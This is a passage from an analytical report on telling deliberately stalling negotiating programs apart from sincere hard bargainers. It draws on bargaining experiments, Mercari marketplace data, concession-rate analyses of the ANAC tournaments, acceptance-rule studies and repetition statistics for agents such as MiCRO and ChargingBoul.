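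To study the cause, they designed a "reverse ultimatum game". A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer must either raise it by at least one token or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. The responder can also say nothing and wait for a better offer. If both players cared only about money and had no deadline, the responder would end up with 24 tokens, since the proposer would always rather add a token than get nothing. A deadline reverses this prediction, because the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, when the responder has no time to refuse and ask for more.

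Gneezy and colleagues had 96 people play 25 games each, with either no deadline or a deadline of one or three minutes. The table gives their results for games with one responder. The failure rates and the proposers' average earnings are calculated from the paper's counts of games and agreements.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 300 | 450 | 450 |
| Games without agreement | 13% | 20% | 22% |
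| Average accepted offer (tokens) | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Proposer's average earnings, counting failures as zero | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |

Agreements in the deadline games came near the deadline. In successful games, the one-minute deadline gave the proposer almost three extra tokens. When failed games are included, the gain was about one token. The players still shared the tokens far more evenly than the theory predicts, apparently because responders would not accept a very small share and proposers knew it.

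The failure rates are the most useful result for judging software, because they show that even sincere people often miss deadlines. Nobody in this experiment could earn anything from delay or from a failed negotiation, yet a fifth of the games with a deadline ended without a deal. The registration of a newer experiment, *Bargaining and Deadlines*, reports that in an earlier study in the same laboratory, about 25% of the rounds in which a deal could have benefited both sides ended in impasse. A literature summary in *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) gives higher figures, from at least a third to more than half, depending on the context.

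Researchers have proposed several reasons why sincere parties wait for the deadline. One is that waiting lets a party make a last-second ultimatum, as proposers could in the reverse ultimatum game. Gneezy and colleagues also mention a model by Fershtman and Seidmann in which a party that has rejected an offer can never later accept a worse one. Such a party might refuse $700 on Monday and then be unable to take $690 on Friday, even if it badly needs the sale. An early offer, once rejected, therefore raises the recipient's minimum, so both sides do better to wait. In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, parties also wait because they fear revealing that their deadline is short.

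Optimism alone can also cause delay. In *Optimism Deadline Effect and Stochastic Deadlines*, parties wait because they overestimate their bargaining power, and the delay can destroy half of the gains from trade. The effect disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers frequently. The paper's example of a random deadline is a market that closes at a random time between 4:50 and 5:10 pm instead of at exactly 5:00.

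A random deadline could help identify stallers, because an optimist waiting for a five o'clock deadline would then have a reason to settle earlier that an agent wanting no deal would lack. It would not expose every staller, since a Hardliner would also keep repeating its price.

### Delay in an online marketplace

Unlike players in laboratory experiments, who can bargain only with each other, online buyers can look elsewhere while they negotiate, which gives them another reason to be slow. Economists have used offer-by-offer records from eBay to compare bargaining theories, but Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, argues that most such work treats each negotiation in isolation. He studied data from 2020 and 2021 from Mercari, Japan's largest marketplace for second-hand goods sold between individuals. At the time, buyers haggled in the public comments below a listing.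 A seller who agreed to a discount lowered the listed price, but the buyer was not obliged to pay.

Buyers often failed to complete the purchase. Sellers were more likely to accept offers from buyers who had promised in their comments to pay immediately, and these buyers backed out less often and completed their purchases faster. In Kuno's model, the difference arises because uncommitted buyers keep searching. They abandon the first seller if they find a better one before paying, and otherwise can still buy at the agreed price.

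A buyer like this falls between a staller and a patient, sincere bargainer. Like a staller, it delays to look elsewhere rather than to get better terms from this seller, but it would still rather buy at the agreed price than end up with nothing. An observer could not tell the difference from its log of offers, because the delay comes after the offers have stopped.

Asking for a commitment is less risky than the test available to the laptop buyer, who could have ended up paying $900. A sincere buyer who is ready to pay loses little by promising to do so. A promise in a comment is easy to break, but eBay introduced a feature that charges the buyer automatically when the seller accepts an offer. Commitment does have a downside for honest buyers. Kuno estimated his model on listings for used iPhones and simulated a rule that stopped buyers from searching while they negotiated. Total welfare rose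 by about 138 yen per listing, but buyers were worse off because sellers raised their list prices and buyers could no longer compare offers. So a buyer who refuses to commit may simply value its other options.

### Why people are a poor baseline for software

Human negotiators normally hold firm for most of the available time and concede near the end, and perhaps one negotiation in five ends without agreement. These standards are hard to apply to software, because a program may lose almost nothing by sending the same offer again. A person in a laboratory, by contrast, gets bored and wants to go home, and Kuno estimates that each further day of searching costs a phone buyer on Mercari 820 yen, or about 7% of what the median buyer thinks the phone is worth.

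In the symmetric example, cutting the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per round lowers the hazard to 0.0075 and extends the limit from 40 rounds to about 400. After 100 identical demands, the probability that the other party is stubborn has risen only from 5% to 11%. The hazard formula assumes no deadline, so these figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that very patient agents could repeat the same demand through an entire 100-round session without giving much reason for suspicion.

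The mix of types may also differ, with the opposite effect. Few people refuse every compromise, whereas a programmer can write a Hardliner in one line of code. If half of the agents in a market were stubborn, the limit in the original example would fall from 40 rounds to about nine, because a flexible agent would soon conclude that its opponent would never concede. Determining whether sincere programs should hold out for more or less time than people therefore requires knowing both how much they lose by waiting and what share of agents are stubborn.

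Both calculations assume that the agents respond to incentives. A Boulware agent with a fixed exponent concedes on the same schedule against every opponent, without estimating whether that opponent is stubborn. Its timing reflects its programmer's choice of *e*, so comparing that timing with data from human bargainers reveals little about whether the agent is sincere.

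## The 2011 competition: concession rates and behaviour in the last seconds

An observer can compare a negotiating program with other programs instead of with people. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) reports that ANAC began in 2010 with seven teams and changed its rules every year. Deals first lost value with delay in 2011, and agents first had outside options in 2012. The 2011 contest makes a good baseline because its rules left little to gain from stalling. A failed negotiation was worth zero to both agents, and a late deal was never worth more than the same deal made early. Almost all the stubbornness in its records therefore came from agents that were trying to reach a deal.

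### The rules of the 2011 final

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the contest and analyses its results. Eighteen teams entered, and the eight best agents in a qualifying round reached the final. Each finalist's team supplied one of the eight scenarios. The smallest, Nice or Die, has three possible deals. In the largest, Energy, an electricity distributor and a large customer negotiate how much the customer will cut its consumption in each of eight periods of the day, which gives 390,625 possible deals. An agent knows its own utility for every deal but not its opponent's, and it is not allowed to carry anything it learns into the next session.

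Each session lasted at most three minutes of real time, on a clock that both agents shared. In four scenarios, delay did not reduce the value of a deal. The steepest discount applied to a negotiation over a laptop's brand, disk and monitor, where a deal at the deadline kept only 42% of its value. Every pair of agents met twice in every scenario, once on each side, for a total of 448 sessions. The organisers ran this tournament three times to decide the ranking and 30 times in total for their analysis, which produced 13,440 sessions.

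HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology, won with an average utility of 0.749. Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University, came second with 0.740, and the other six scored between 0.617 and 0.686. HardHeaded lowers its demands along a curve its designers chose in advance. It models its opponent only to pick, among offers about equally good for itself, the one the opponent will probably like best. Several of the agents it beat used machine learning to adapt their concessions.

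### Measuring how much an agent concedes

To see which kind of bargaining had paid off, the organisers needed a number for how much each agent had conceded. The utility of the final deal would not do, because a failed negotiation scores zero however much ground an agent gave. Baarslag and colleagues instead used *m*, the lowest utility that the agent asked for in any of its own offers. They compared it with the agent's "full yield utility" (FYU), which is what the agent would get from the opponent's favourite deal. An agent can always get that much, since any sensible opponent would accept its own favourite. The concession rate is

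CR = (1 − *m*)/(1 − FYU),

with a maximum of 1.

In Nice or Die, the agents can choose a selfish deal worth 1 to one of them and 0.16 to the other, the same deal reversed, or a fair deal worth 0.3 to each. Suppose an agent offers the selfish deal that favours it twice, then the fair deal, then the selfish deal again. Its lowest demand is 0.3 and its FYU is 0.16, so its concession rate is 0.7/0.84, or 5/6. An agent that offered the fair deal throughout would have the same rate, although the first agent made only one concession and withdrew it in its next offer.

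The rate also leaves out the offers an agent accepts. The Boulware laptop seller's rate was 0.70 when measured on a scale from the list price of $900 to the dealer's price of $600, with the sale at $690 included. By the competition's definition, its rate is only 0.5, because the scale runs down to the buyer's favourite price of $500 and the lowest price the seller itself asked for was $700. A seller that came all the way down to the dealer's price would reach just 0.75. The definition suits the 2011 rules, under which an agent got nothing if it failed to reach a deal, but it understates how far an agent with a good reservation value has moved.

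### Two fixed opponents

The organisers then had each finalist and five standard strategies negotiate with two simple programs. One, Conceder Linear, lowers its demand at a steady pace (*e* = 1 in the formula for time-dependent tactics) from its best deal to its worst. The other is a Hardliner. Neither adapts to its opponent, so differences in the results come mostly from the agent under test. Baarslag and colleagues avoided opponents that make random offers or accept immediately, because either could end the session before the agent had shown how it bargains. The table gives concession rates averaged over all eight scenarios, both sides and 30 repetitions.

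| Agent | Against Conceder Linear | Against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Boulware (*e* = 0.2) | 0.162 | 1.000 |
| Conceder Linear (*e* = 1) | 0.414 | 1.000 |
| Conceder (*e* = 2) | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.419 | 0.987 |
| Gahboninho | 0.219 | 0.907 |
| Random Walker (random offers) | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent | 0.169 | 0.876 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.239 | 0.667 |
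| BRAMAgent | 0.141 | 0.642 |
| HardHeaded (winner) | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| AgentK2 | 0.232 | 0.435 |
| Hardliner | 0.000 | 0.000 |

HardHeaded is hard to tell from a Hardliner when the opponent is Conceder Linear. Their concession rates differ by 0.041, and HardHeaded's rate had a standard deviation of 0.027 across repetitions. When the opponent is the Hardliner, the rates differ by 0.622 and the standard deviation is 0.039. The Boulware agent and TheNegotiator also concede little to Conceder Linear, but both give in completely to the Hardliner.

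A patient agent facing a conceding opponent can reach a deal before it has to concede much. Suppose that whatever one side gains, the other loses. At time *t*, Conceder Linear offers the agent a utility of *t*, while a Boulware agent with *e* = 0.2 demands 1 − *t*^5. Their offers meet when about 75% of the time has passed, and by then the Boulware agent has conceded a quarter of its range. The measured concession rate is lower, probably because most of the scenarios contain deals that suit both sides. With *e* = 0.02, the offers meet when 94% of the time has passed, and the agent has conceded less than 6%, hardly more than a Hardliner.

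Holding firm against such an opponent is also good play. Agents that conceded less to Conceder Linear earned more from it, and differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in their utility. Refusing to concede is very weak evidence of stalling, because any agent that wants a high price would do the same.

A Hardliner never improves its offer, so an agent facing one must give in completely or get nothing. A partial concession earns no more than none at all, which is probably why concession rates accounted for only 20% of the variation in utility here. This also makes a middling average concession rate like HardHeaded's 0.622 hard to interpret, because the agent may have given in entirely in some scenarios and stopped far short in others.

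Stubborn agents can fail to agree even when both would gain from a deal. In Energy, where the two sides' interests conflict strongly, HardHeaded and ValueModelAgent each scored zero against a copy of themselves, and they also failed to agree with each other. HardHeaded won the tournament because most of its opponents conceded. Baarslag and colleagues found a stable mix of strategies in Energy, with seven copies of Gahboninho and one of HardHeaded. The HardHeaded agent scores highest in that mix, but a Gahboninho agent that switched to HardHeaded would do worse, because it would then face another agent that hardly concedes.

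A further difficulty is that an agent's stubbornness can depend on its opponent's behaviour, as Gahboninho's does. Gahboninho first concedes a little, to a utility of 0.9, and watches how the opponent responds. If the opponent concedes or adapts, Gahboninho concedes almost nothing more, but if the opponent is even more stubborn, it yields to avoid a breakdown. Baarslag (2014), in *What to Bid and When to Stop*, describes this as a choice between being a teacher, who holds firm so that the opponent adapts, and a learner, who adapts. A buyer facing an immovable Gahboninho may therefore have caused the standoff by conceding too readily, and could end it by holding firm.

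### When a sincere agent refuses a Hardliner

The Hardliner test separated the 2011 agents well partly because they had no alternative to a deal. Suppose the laptop seller, which can get $600 from the dealer, meets a buyer that keeps offering $500 until the deadline. The seller should refuse every time. If it recognises early that the buyer will never move, it has no reason to lower its price, and its concession rate will be zero.

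An observer can partly repair the test by having the buyer repeat a price that is clearly worth more to the seller than its fallback, such as $700. The Boulware seller would accept $700 in round 98, when its own price reaches that level, but a staller would not. To choose the price, the buyer needs at least a rough idea of the seller's fallback. A seller that insists on $900 would also fail the test, even if it sincerely wanted to sell.

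A tournament gives sincere agents another reason to refuse. Giving in to a Hardliner in Nice or Die earns an agent 0.16 and its rival 1, so an agent that cares about its rank may give up the 0.16 to deny its rival the 1. *ChargingBoul* (2025), a recent tournament agent, uses this reasoning. Near the end of a session it makes drastic concessions to opponents that behave like Boulware agents but none to Hardliners, because a Hardliner loses more from a failed session than ChargingBoul does. ChargingBoul benefits when talks with a Hardliner fail, but it gains nothing by prolonging them and would accept better terms.

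A different scoring rule could have produced real stalling. Baarslag and colleagues considered ranking agents by how many sessions they won instead of by average utility. They warned that agents would then try above all else to outscore the opponent, for example by delaying agreement in a scenario where delay makes the deal less valuable. Such an agent would benefit from the passing of time itself, although nobody had programmed it to stall.

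In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) ran the same experiment on the 2010 agents and included Simple Nice Tit for Tat, a program that copies its opponent's last move. It had a concession rate of 0.42 against the conceding opponent and 0.01 against the Hardliner. An observer needs both fixed opponents, because one who used only the Hardliner would have mistaken this cooperative agent for one that never concedes.

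Baarslag and colleagues sorted the 2010 agents into four groups by their concession rates against two opponents, one that concedes and the Hardliner. Conceders yield to both, while Competitors yield little to either. Inverters, like Boulware agents, yield to the Hardliner but hold firm against the conceding opponent. Matchers yield to the conceding opponent but hold firm against the Hardliner, and Simple Nice Tit for Tat was the only agent in this group. A staller that never conceded would count as a Competitor, but so did three of the top four agents in the 2010 contest, including the winner, Agent K, with rates of 0.12 and 0.18. These agents had nothing to gain from a failed negotiation, so low rates against both opponents are compatible with sincere and successful bargaining.

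The rates also depend on the scenarios. Agent K entered the 2011 competition unchanged under the name AgentK2, but its concession rate against the Hardliner rose from 0.18 in 2010 to 0.435. The 2010 experiment used two scenarios without discounting, while the 2011 experiment used eight, half of them with discounting. An observer who treated rates below, say, 0.3 as suspicious would have flagged the agent in 2010 but not in 2011.

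### Adding time to the concession rate

The 2011 table gives a Conceder and a Boulware agent the same rate against the Hardliner, 1.000, although one gives way early and the other late. The 2010 paper had already defined a version of the measure that separates them. It takes the lowest utility the agent has asked for up to time *t*, and calculates the concession rate from that:

CR(*t*) = (1 − max(*m*(*t*), FYU))/(1 − FYU).

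In their tables, however, Baarslag and colleagues reported only the value at the end, and the 2011 analysis and Baarslag's thesis did the same.

The next table gives rough estimates of the missing curves against a Hardliner, assuming that the opponent's favourite deal is worth nothing to the agent and that each agent asks for exactly its current target. BRAMAgent, a 2011 finalist, lowers its target in steps. It demands 93% of the maximum utility for the first minute, 85% until 150 seconds, 70% until 175 seconds and 20% in the last five seconds.

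| Share of time passed | Conceder (*e* = 2) | Boulware (*e* = 0.2) | BRAMAgent | Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |

Halfway through the negotiation, the Boulware agent is much closer to the Hardliner than to the Conceder. With 3% of the time left, BRAMAgent has made less than half of its eventual concessions. The change would be even more abrupt in Nice or Die, where an agent that kept strictly to BRAMAgent's targets could offer only its own favourite deal for 175 seconds. Its concession rate would stay at zero until the fair deal became acceptable, then jump to 5/6.

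The time-based rate can never fall, because it records the lowest demand so far. It therefore does not show retractions, which the National Labor Relations Board counted against the Washington hospital. An observer has to check the offers themselves to find them.

### What the finalists did at the end

Several other 2011 finalists had special rules for the end of a session. In its tougher mode, TheNegotiator spends most of the session making offers that are very good for itself and makes other offers only in the last seconds. It also estimates how many moves remain so it can accept an offer before the deadline. When time is almost up, Gahboninho proposes the best offer it has received from its opponent.

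ValueModelAgent starts with the best 2% of deals for itself and concedes very little during the first 80% of the session. Between 80% and 90%, if the opponent is still not compromising, ValueModelAgent gives up at most half of the remaining difference. After 90%, it "sleeps", and then makes what its designers call a final offer. If the opponent is still sending offers after that, ValueModelAgent sends back the best one it has received.

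ValueModelAgent probably sleeps to leave the opponent too little time to refuse and ask for more, a tactic also open to proposers in the reverse ultimatum game. To an observer, this would look a lot like stalling. The agent barely concedes for most of the session, then falls silent with 18 seconds left on a shared clock, which uses up the opponent's time as well as its own. But it earns nothing without a deal, and it ends its silence with an offer.

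ValueModelAgent finished last, mainly because it averaged only 0.137 in Nice or Die and 0.037 in Energy, the two scenarios with the strongest conflict of interest. Sleeping may have contributed, but its designers had also set it to reject any deal with a utility below 0.7. In Nice or Die, only its own favourite deal is worth that much, so it accepts nothing else, just like a Hardliner, and refuses a fair deal worth 0.3 even when the alternative is zero.

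By the following year, some designers were leaving their last concession even later. *AgentLG* (Golosman, 2012) describes an entry to the 2012 competition that, once 99.95% of the time has passed, proposes the opponent's best offer if it is worth more than the agent's own reservation value. In a three-minute session, that leaves 0.09 seconds. Until then, the agent closes at most half of the gap between the two sides. A log that recorded only whole seconds would show the concession and the deadline at the same moment.

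### Why real-time deadlines encourage late concessions

With a fixed number of rounds, an agent can identify the last offer and plan backwards from it. In real time, the number of offers left depends on how long the opponent takes to compute each reply, so the agent cannot determine it in advance. TheNegotiator therefore has to estimate its remaining moves, and designers rely on rules of thumb, such as a lower threshold for the last five seconds.

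These programs lose very few opportunities by waiting. According to Baarslag and colleagues, two agents can easily exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes. At 30,000 offers per session, the last five seconds contain more than 800, far more than most human negotiations reach. An agent can therefore hold firm for 97% of the session and still have time to explore hundreds of possible compromises.

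The same plan would be too risky on a slower connection. If each offer took a second to arrive, BRAMAgent would have only about five offers left when it lowered its threshold to 20%, and one long delay could prevent a deal. The organisers doubted that such fast exchanges were realistic and suggested a minimum delay between offers for future competitions. Before treating a missed deadline as a sign of bad faith, an observer should therefore check how many offers the agent could still have made once its late concession was due.

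### Acceptance rules and failed deals

An agreement also requires one of the agents to accept in time. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, tested how much an agent's rule for accepting offers affects its results. They took three of the best agents from 2010, kept the part that makes offers, and replaced the part that accepts them. For each new rule, they ran 2,520 three-minute sessions against the seven 2010 agents, in four scenarios without discounting. They removed the opponents' ability to accept, so that only the rule under test could close a deal.

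| Acceptance rule | Sessions with a deal | Average utility of the deals | Average utility of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Accept anything worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Accept anything at least as good as one's own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| Accept anything after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Combined rule | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

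The last column is roughly the product of the two before it, since failed sessions count as zero. A demanding agent gets better deals but fewer of them, a trade-off Baarslag and colleagues call the acceptance dilemma. The best fixed threshold they found was 0.55, but the right value varied widely between scenarios, and an agent that does not know its opponent's preferences cannot easily work it out.

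The combined rule did best. It accepts any offer at least as good as the agent's own next offer. After 98% of the time has passed, it also accepts an offer at least as good as the best one received in a recent period equal in length to the time remaining. With three seconds left, for example, the agent accepts the current offer if no offer in the previous three seconds was better. The agents' original acceptance rules averaged a utility of 0.737, so even top entries could have scored higher with a different acceptance rule.

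The deals column is the most important one for an observer looking for stallers. The same three bidding programs failed to reach agreement in 0% to 64% of sessions, depending on their rule for accepting offers, and none of these agents gained anything from a failure. Even the common rule of comparing an offer with one's own next offer failed in 19% of sessions, because it works only if the bidding program concedes enough before the deadline.

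Suppose a staller never signs. If sincere agents in a market fail to reach agreement 19% of the time, a failed negotiation is about five times as likely with a staller as with a sincere agent. If the sincere agents all use the 0.9 threshold, it is only about 1.6 times as likely. If they all use the combined rule, they would fail so rarely that a single failure would be strong evidence of stalling. Sincere agents probably fail less often in practice than these figures imply, because the opponents in the experiment could not accept offers. Even so, an observer cannot judge a failed negotiation without knowing how agents in that market usually decide to accept.

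A programming error can have the same effect as an unsuitable rule. Agent Smith, from the 2010 competition, conceded completely to the Hardliner, with a concession rate of 1.00. It still finished last, which Baarslag and colleagues attribute to a mistake in its acceptance code. A buyer whose good offers it rejected might have suspected it of stalling, but Agent Smith's own offers became steadily more generous.

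When agents have outside options, an observer can also look at whether they leave. Under the 2011 rules, walking out was worth zero, so agents had no reason to do it. Baarslag and colleagues point out that an agent may do better to end the talks early when deals and outside options both lose value over time. Suppose the dealer's offer to the laptop seller, worth 0.25 at the start, loses 1% of its value each round. A seller that gives up on a hopeless buyer after ten rounds still gets about 0.23, while one that stays for all 100 gets 0.09. A sincere seller that sees no prospect of a deal would leave, while a staller would stay because it needs the talks to continue. However, a seller that wrongly expects the buyer to improve its offer would also stay.

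## Repeated offers and programs that recognise a bidding strategy

A high rate of repeated offers does not by itself show that an agent is stalling, even though each repeat uses up a turn without giving anything away. Repeated offers are very common. *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* (Mohammad, 2025) cites evaluations of the alternating-offers protocol in which more than 75% of offers were repeats. Mohammad attributes this to the protocol, because an agent that wastes time will probably get more concessions from its partner. An agent that repeats offers for that reason is bargaining hard rather than stalling.

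### Identical bids and silent steps

The repetition rate counts identical bids anywhere in the log. *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies* (Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, 2011) instead proposes comparing each offer with the agent's previous one and classifying the step by its effect on both sides' utilities.

| Step | Agent's own utility | Opponent's utility |
|---|---|---|
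| Concession | Falls | Rises or stays the same |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls or stays the same |
| Fortunate | Rises | Rises |
| Unfortunate | Falls or stays the same | Falls |
| Nice | Stays the same | Rises |
| Silent | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Silent steps were added to cover agents that repeat their offers, but a step can be silent without a repeat. Suppose the laptop seller asks for $900 with a black case, then a grey case, then a blue one. Every step is silent because neither side cares about the colour, but the seller's repetition rate is 0%. A staller could avoid repeating an offer in this way until it ran out of colours. Conversely, a seller that alternates between $900 and $850 soon has a repetition rate close to 100% without taking a silent step.

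Silent steps are harder to measure because the observer needs both sides' utilities, or estimates of them, and has to decide how small a change to ignore. Hindriks and colleagues suggest some tolerance, and give a loss of 0.005 as an example of a change that might count as none. With that threshold, an observer can miss concessions in long sessions. For example, a Boulware agent with *e* = 0.2 might concede its whole range, with the opponent gaining whatever it loses. Over 100 rounds, its steps are smaller than 0.005 until about round 56. If it makes 15,000 offers, as an agent can in a three-minute session, its largest step is about 0.0003, so every step would count as silent despite the full concession. Comparing offers a fixed share of the session apart, say 1%, would avoid this.

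### A protocol that ends when both sides stand still

Some protocols limit repetition directly. In the monotonic concession protocol, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) summarise from their earlier work, both agents make their offers at the same time. In each later round, an agent either repeats its last offer or makes one that is better for the opponent. The agents reach a deal when one offers at least as much as the other demands. If both repeat their offers in the same round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

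Endriss (2006) explains in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* why this process always ends. Each concession moves an agent to a deal its opponent likes better, and the number of possible deals is finite. If the laptop seller starts at $900, the buyer starts at $500 and prices are in whole dollars, the talks can last at most 400 more rounds, because at least one of them must concede at least a dollar each round.

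A staller can still repeat its offer for as long as the buyer keeps conceding. If the buyer stands still for one round, the seller has to concede or end the talks. A seller that gains from delay could then continue only by conceding, perhaps a dollar at a time, and would move closer to a sale it does not want. A seller that gains from the lack of a deal would stand still and end the talks, as would a Hardliner. The rule therefore shortens the standoff but does not show the buyer which of these two it faced.

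Repeating an offer can also be the right move for a sincere agent under this protocol. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the agent with less to lose from a breakdown should stand firm. If no deal is worth zero, agent *i*'s willingness to risk one is

*Z*ᵢ = (*u*ᵢ(own offer) − *u*ᵢ(other's offer))/*u*ᵢ(own offer),

and the agent with the lower *Z* should concede. Suppose the seller asks $900 and the buyer offers $700, and measure utility in dollars gained over no deal. The seller would gain $300 at its own price and $100 at the buyer's, so its *Z* is 0.67. The buyer, who can get the same laptop elsewhere for $950, would gain $250 or $50, so its *Z* is 0.8. The seller should therefore concede and the buyer should repeat its offer.

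Endriss also identifies two ways in which such talks could go on forever. With three or more agents, designers have to decide what counts as a concession. If an offer counts when it is better for just one opponent, an agent can alternate between two offers, each better for a different opponent, and never come closer to a deal. An agent can also fail to reply. Endriss suggests a time limit, such as a minute, after which silence counts as a refusal to concede.

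*Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) analyses a protocol in which neither side can repeat an offer that either has made, so a negotiation over 20 possible deals lasts at most 20 offers. The analysis assumes that both sides prefer any deal to none, which excludes stallers. Under the TAU protocol that Mohammad describes, an agent may repeat an offer, but must then keep repeating it for the rest of the negotiation. A single repeat is therefore a final offer, and the repetition rate shows only how early the agent made it.

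### How much repetition to expect without stalling

Under alternating offers, an agent can repeat itself by chance. Suppose that *K* bids meet its target utility and it draws one of them at random each time. A particular bid fails to come up in one draw with probability 1 − 1/*K*, and in all of *n* draws with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*. The expected number of distinct bids is therefore

*K*(1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*).

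If an agent picks each of its *n* offers at random from *K* equally likely bids, it is expected to make *K*(1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*n*) distinct bids. The remaining offers are repeats, so the expected repetition rate is 1 minus this number divided by *n*. With *K* = 20 and *n* = 60, 0.95^60 is about 0.046, so the agent is expected to make 20 × 0.954 = 19.1 distinct bids, and the expected repetition rate is 1 − 19.1/60, or 68%.

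| Bids that meet the target (*K*) | 10 offers | 60 offers | 600 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 55% | 92% | 99% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 97% |
| 100 | 4% | 25% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 3% | 25% |

None of the agents in this table is stalling or even reacting to its opponent. A repeat rate of 68% after 60 offers would be unremarkable if 20 bids met the agent's target, but very surprising if 1,000 did. Session length matters as much, so an observer can't compare a 60-offer log with a 600-offer log without correcting for it.

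The observer rarely knows *K*, which depends on the agent's private utility function and target, but can estimate it from the log. If an agent makes 60 offers by choosing at random among 20 bids, the number of distinct bids has a standard deviation of only 0.9, so a log with six distinct bids practically rules this out. But the same log fits random choice among six, and a sincere agent with a high target might have no more than six acceptable bids. An agent that always picks the best bid above its target would repeat itself even more.

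In small scenarios, every agent has to repeat offers. If a negotiation has 18 possible deals and each side makes 100 offers, at least 82 of each agent's offers must be repeats, even if the agent concedes all the way down to its worst deal.

A change in how often an agent repeats offers is more informative than the rate itself. When an agent lowers its target, more bids meet it, so new ones appear in the log. An observer can see this without knowing anyone's utilities, but it is weaker evidence than a measured concession because a staller could also introduce new bids that are worthless to its opponent.

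### Agents that repeat on purpose

MiCRO ("Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers") is a negotiating agent that repeats its earlier offers by rule. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025), the agent lists every possible deal in order of its own preference. It proposes the next deal on the list if it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent and the deal is worth at least its reservation value. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.

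MiCRO's repetition rate therefore depends mostly on its opponent. Against an opponent that makes a new offer every time, MiCRO does the same until it reaches its reservation value, and its rate stays at zero. Against a Hardliner, it makes two distinct offers and then only repeats earlier offers, which gives a rate of 98% over 100 rounds. An observer who saw only MiCRO's side of the log might conclude that it was stalling, when it was waiting for the opponent to make a new offer.

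Two agents that wait for each other can waste a whole session. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) reports a rerun of the 2022 competition in which a failed negotiation was worth zero to both sides. MiCRO averaged 0.104 against an agent called ProcrastinAgent, which averaged 0.085. Most of their sessions must have ended without a deal, although neither agent could gain from that.

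The rule is still strong. MiCRO came tenth of 19 in the rerun, but Renting also asked which agent people would choose if they knew how every pair performed. If both sides choose MiCRO, each earns 0.820 on average, and neither can do better by switching to any of the other 18 agents. The same was true of only one other agent, SuperAgent, and two copies of it earned less. Deliberately repeating offers keeps MiCRO from conceding more often than its opponent, but it also loses MiCRO some deals with agents that hardly concede.

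With three agents, the same rule can cause an unintended standoff. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues first had each agent wait to make a new offer until both of the others had made as many distinct offers as it had. Suppose one agent is behind the others but accepts an offer it has just received instead of making a new one. If the third agent rejects that offer, the accepting agent's count has not risen, so the other two keep waiting for it and repeat their old offers. The same thing can happen in every round. A log of this version would have shown all three agents repeating themselves indefinitely, even though they were all willing to make a deal. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved the problem by counting an acceptance as a new offer.

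### What ChargingBoul counts

*ChargingBoul* describes an agent that tries to work out what kind of opponent it faces from logs of that opponent's offers. It competed in 2022, when each agent negotiated with every other agent 50 times in a row, with new preferences each time, and could save data between sessions. After each session, ChargingBoul calculates two indices from the opponent's offers and uses them to plan its next session with the same opponent.

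The first is the "unique bid index". ChargingBoul splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half and counts the distinct bids in each. If the later half has more, it adds one to the index and repeats the procedure on that half. Otherwise it stops. Suppose an opponent makes 3,200 offers, repeating a single bid until the last 100, which are all different. The later half has more distinct bids in the first five comparisons. In the sixth, each half has 50, so the index stops at 5.

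The index therefore counts halvings, and measures how late the opponent's bids became more varied. It doesn't measure how often bids are repeated or show whether the later bids are better for ChargingBoul. The "average utility index" shows whether they are better, using the same procedure to compare the average utility to ChargingBoul of the offers in each half.

An opponent with a unique bid index of 5 or more counts as a Boulware agent. Otherwise, it counts as a Hardliner if its average utility index is 2 or less, and as a Conceder if it is higher. ChargingBoul then follows a Boulware curve of its own, and against Boulware opponents it sets the exponent to

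*e* = 0.2 × 2^(5 − index).

ChargingBoul concedes later to opponents that concede later, since an index of 5 gives an exponent of 0.2 and an index of 7 gives 0.05. It makes its most drastic concessions after a fraction 1 − 0.5^index of the time has passed. With an index of 5, it lowers the least it will accept from 0.5 to 0.3 once 96.9% of the time has passed. An opponent with the same curve and an exponent of 0.2 would be within about 15% of its own minimum by then.

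These labels would not identify a staller. A staller that repeats one bid scores zero on both indices and counts as a Hardliner. If it draws at random from a fixed set of bids, each comparison of average utilities is roughly a coin toss. It would win three in a row about one time in eight, and ChargingBoul would then usually label it a Conceder. If a staller added a variety of useless bids near the end, ChargingBoul would label it a Boulware agent and make late concessions to it.

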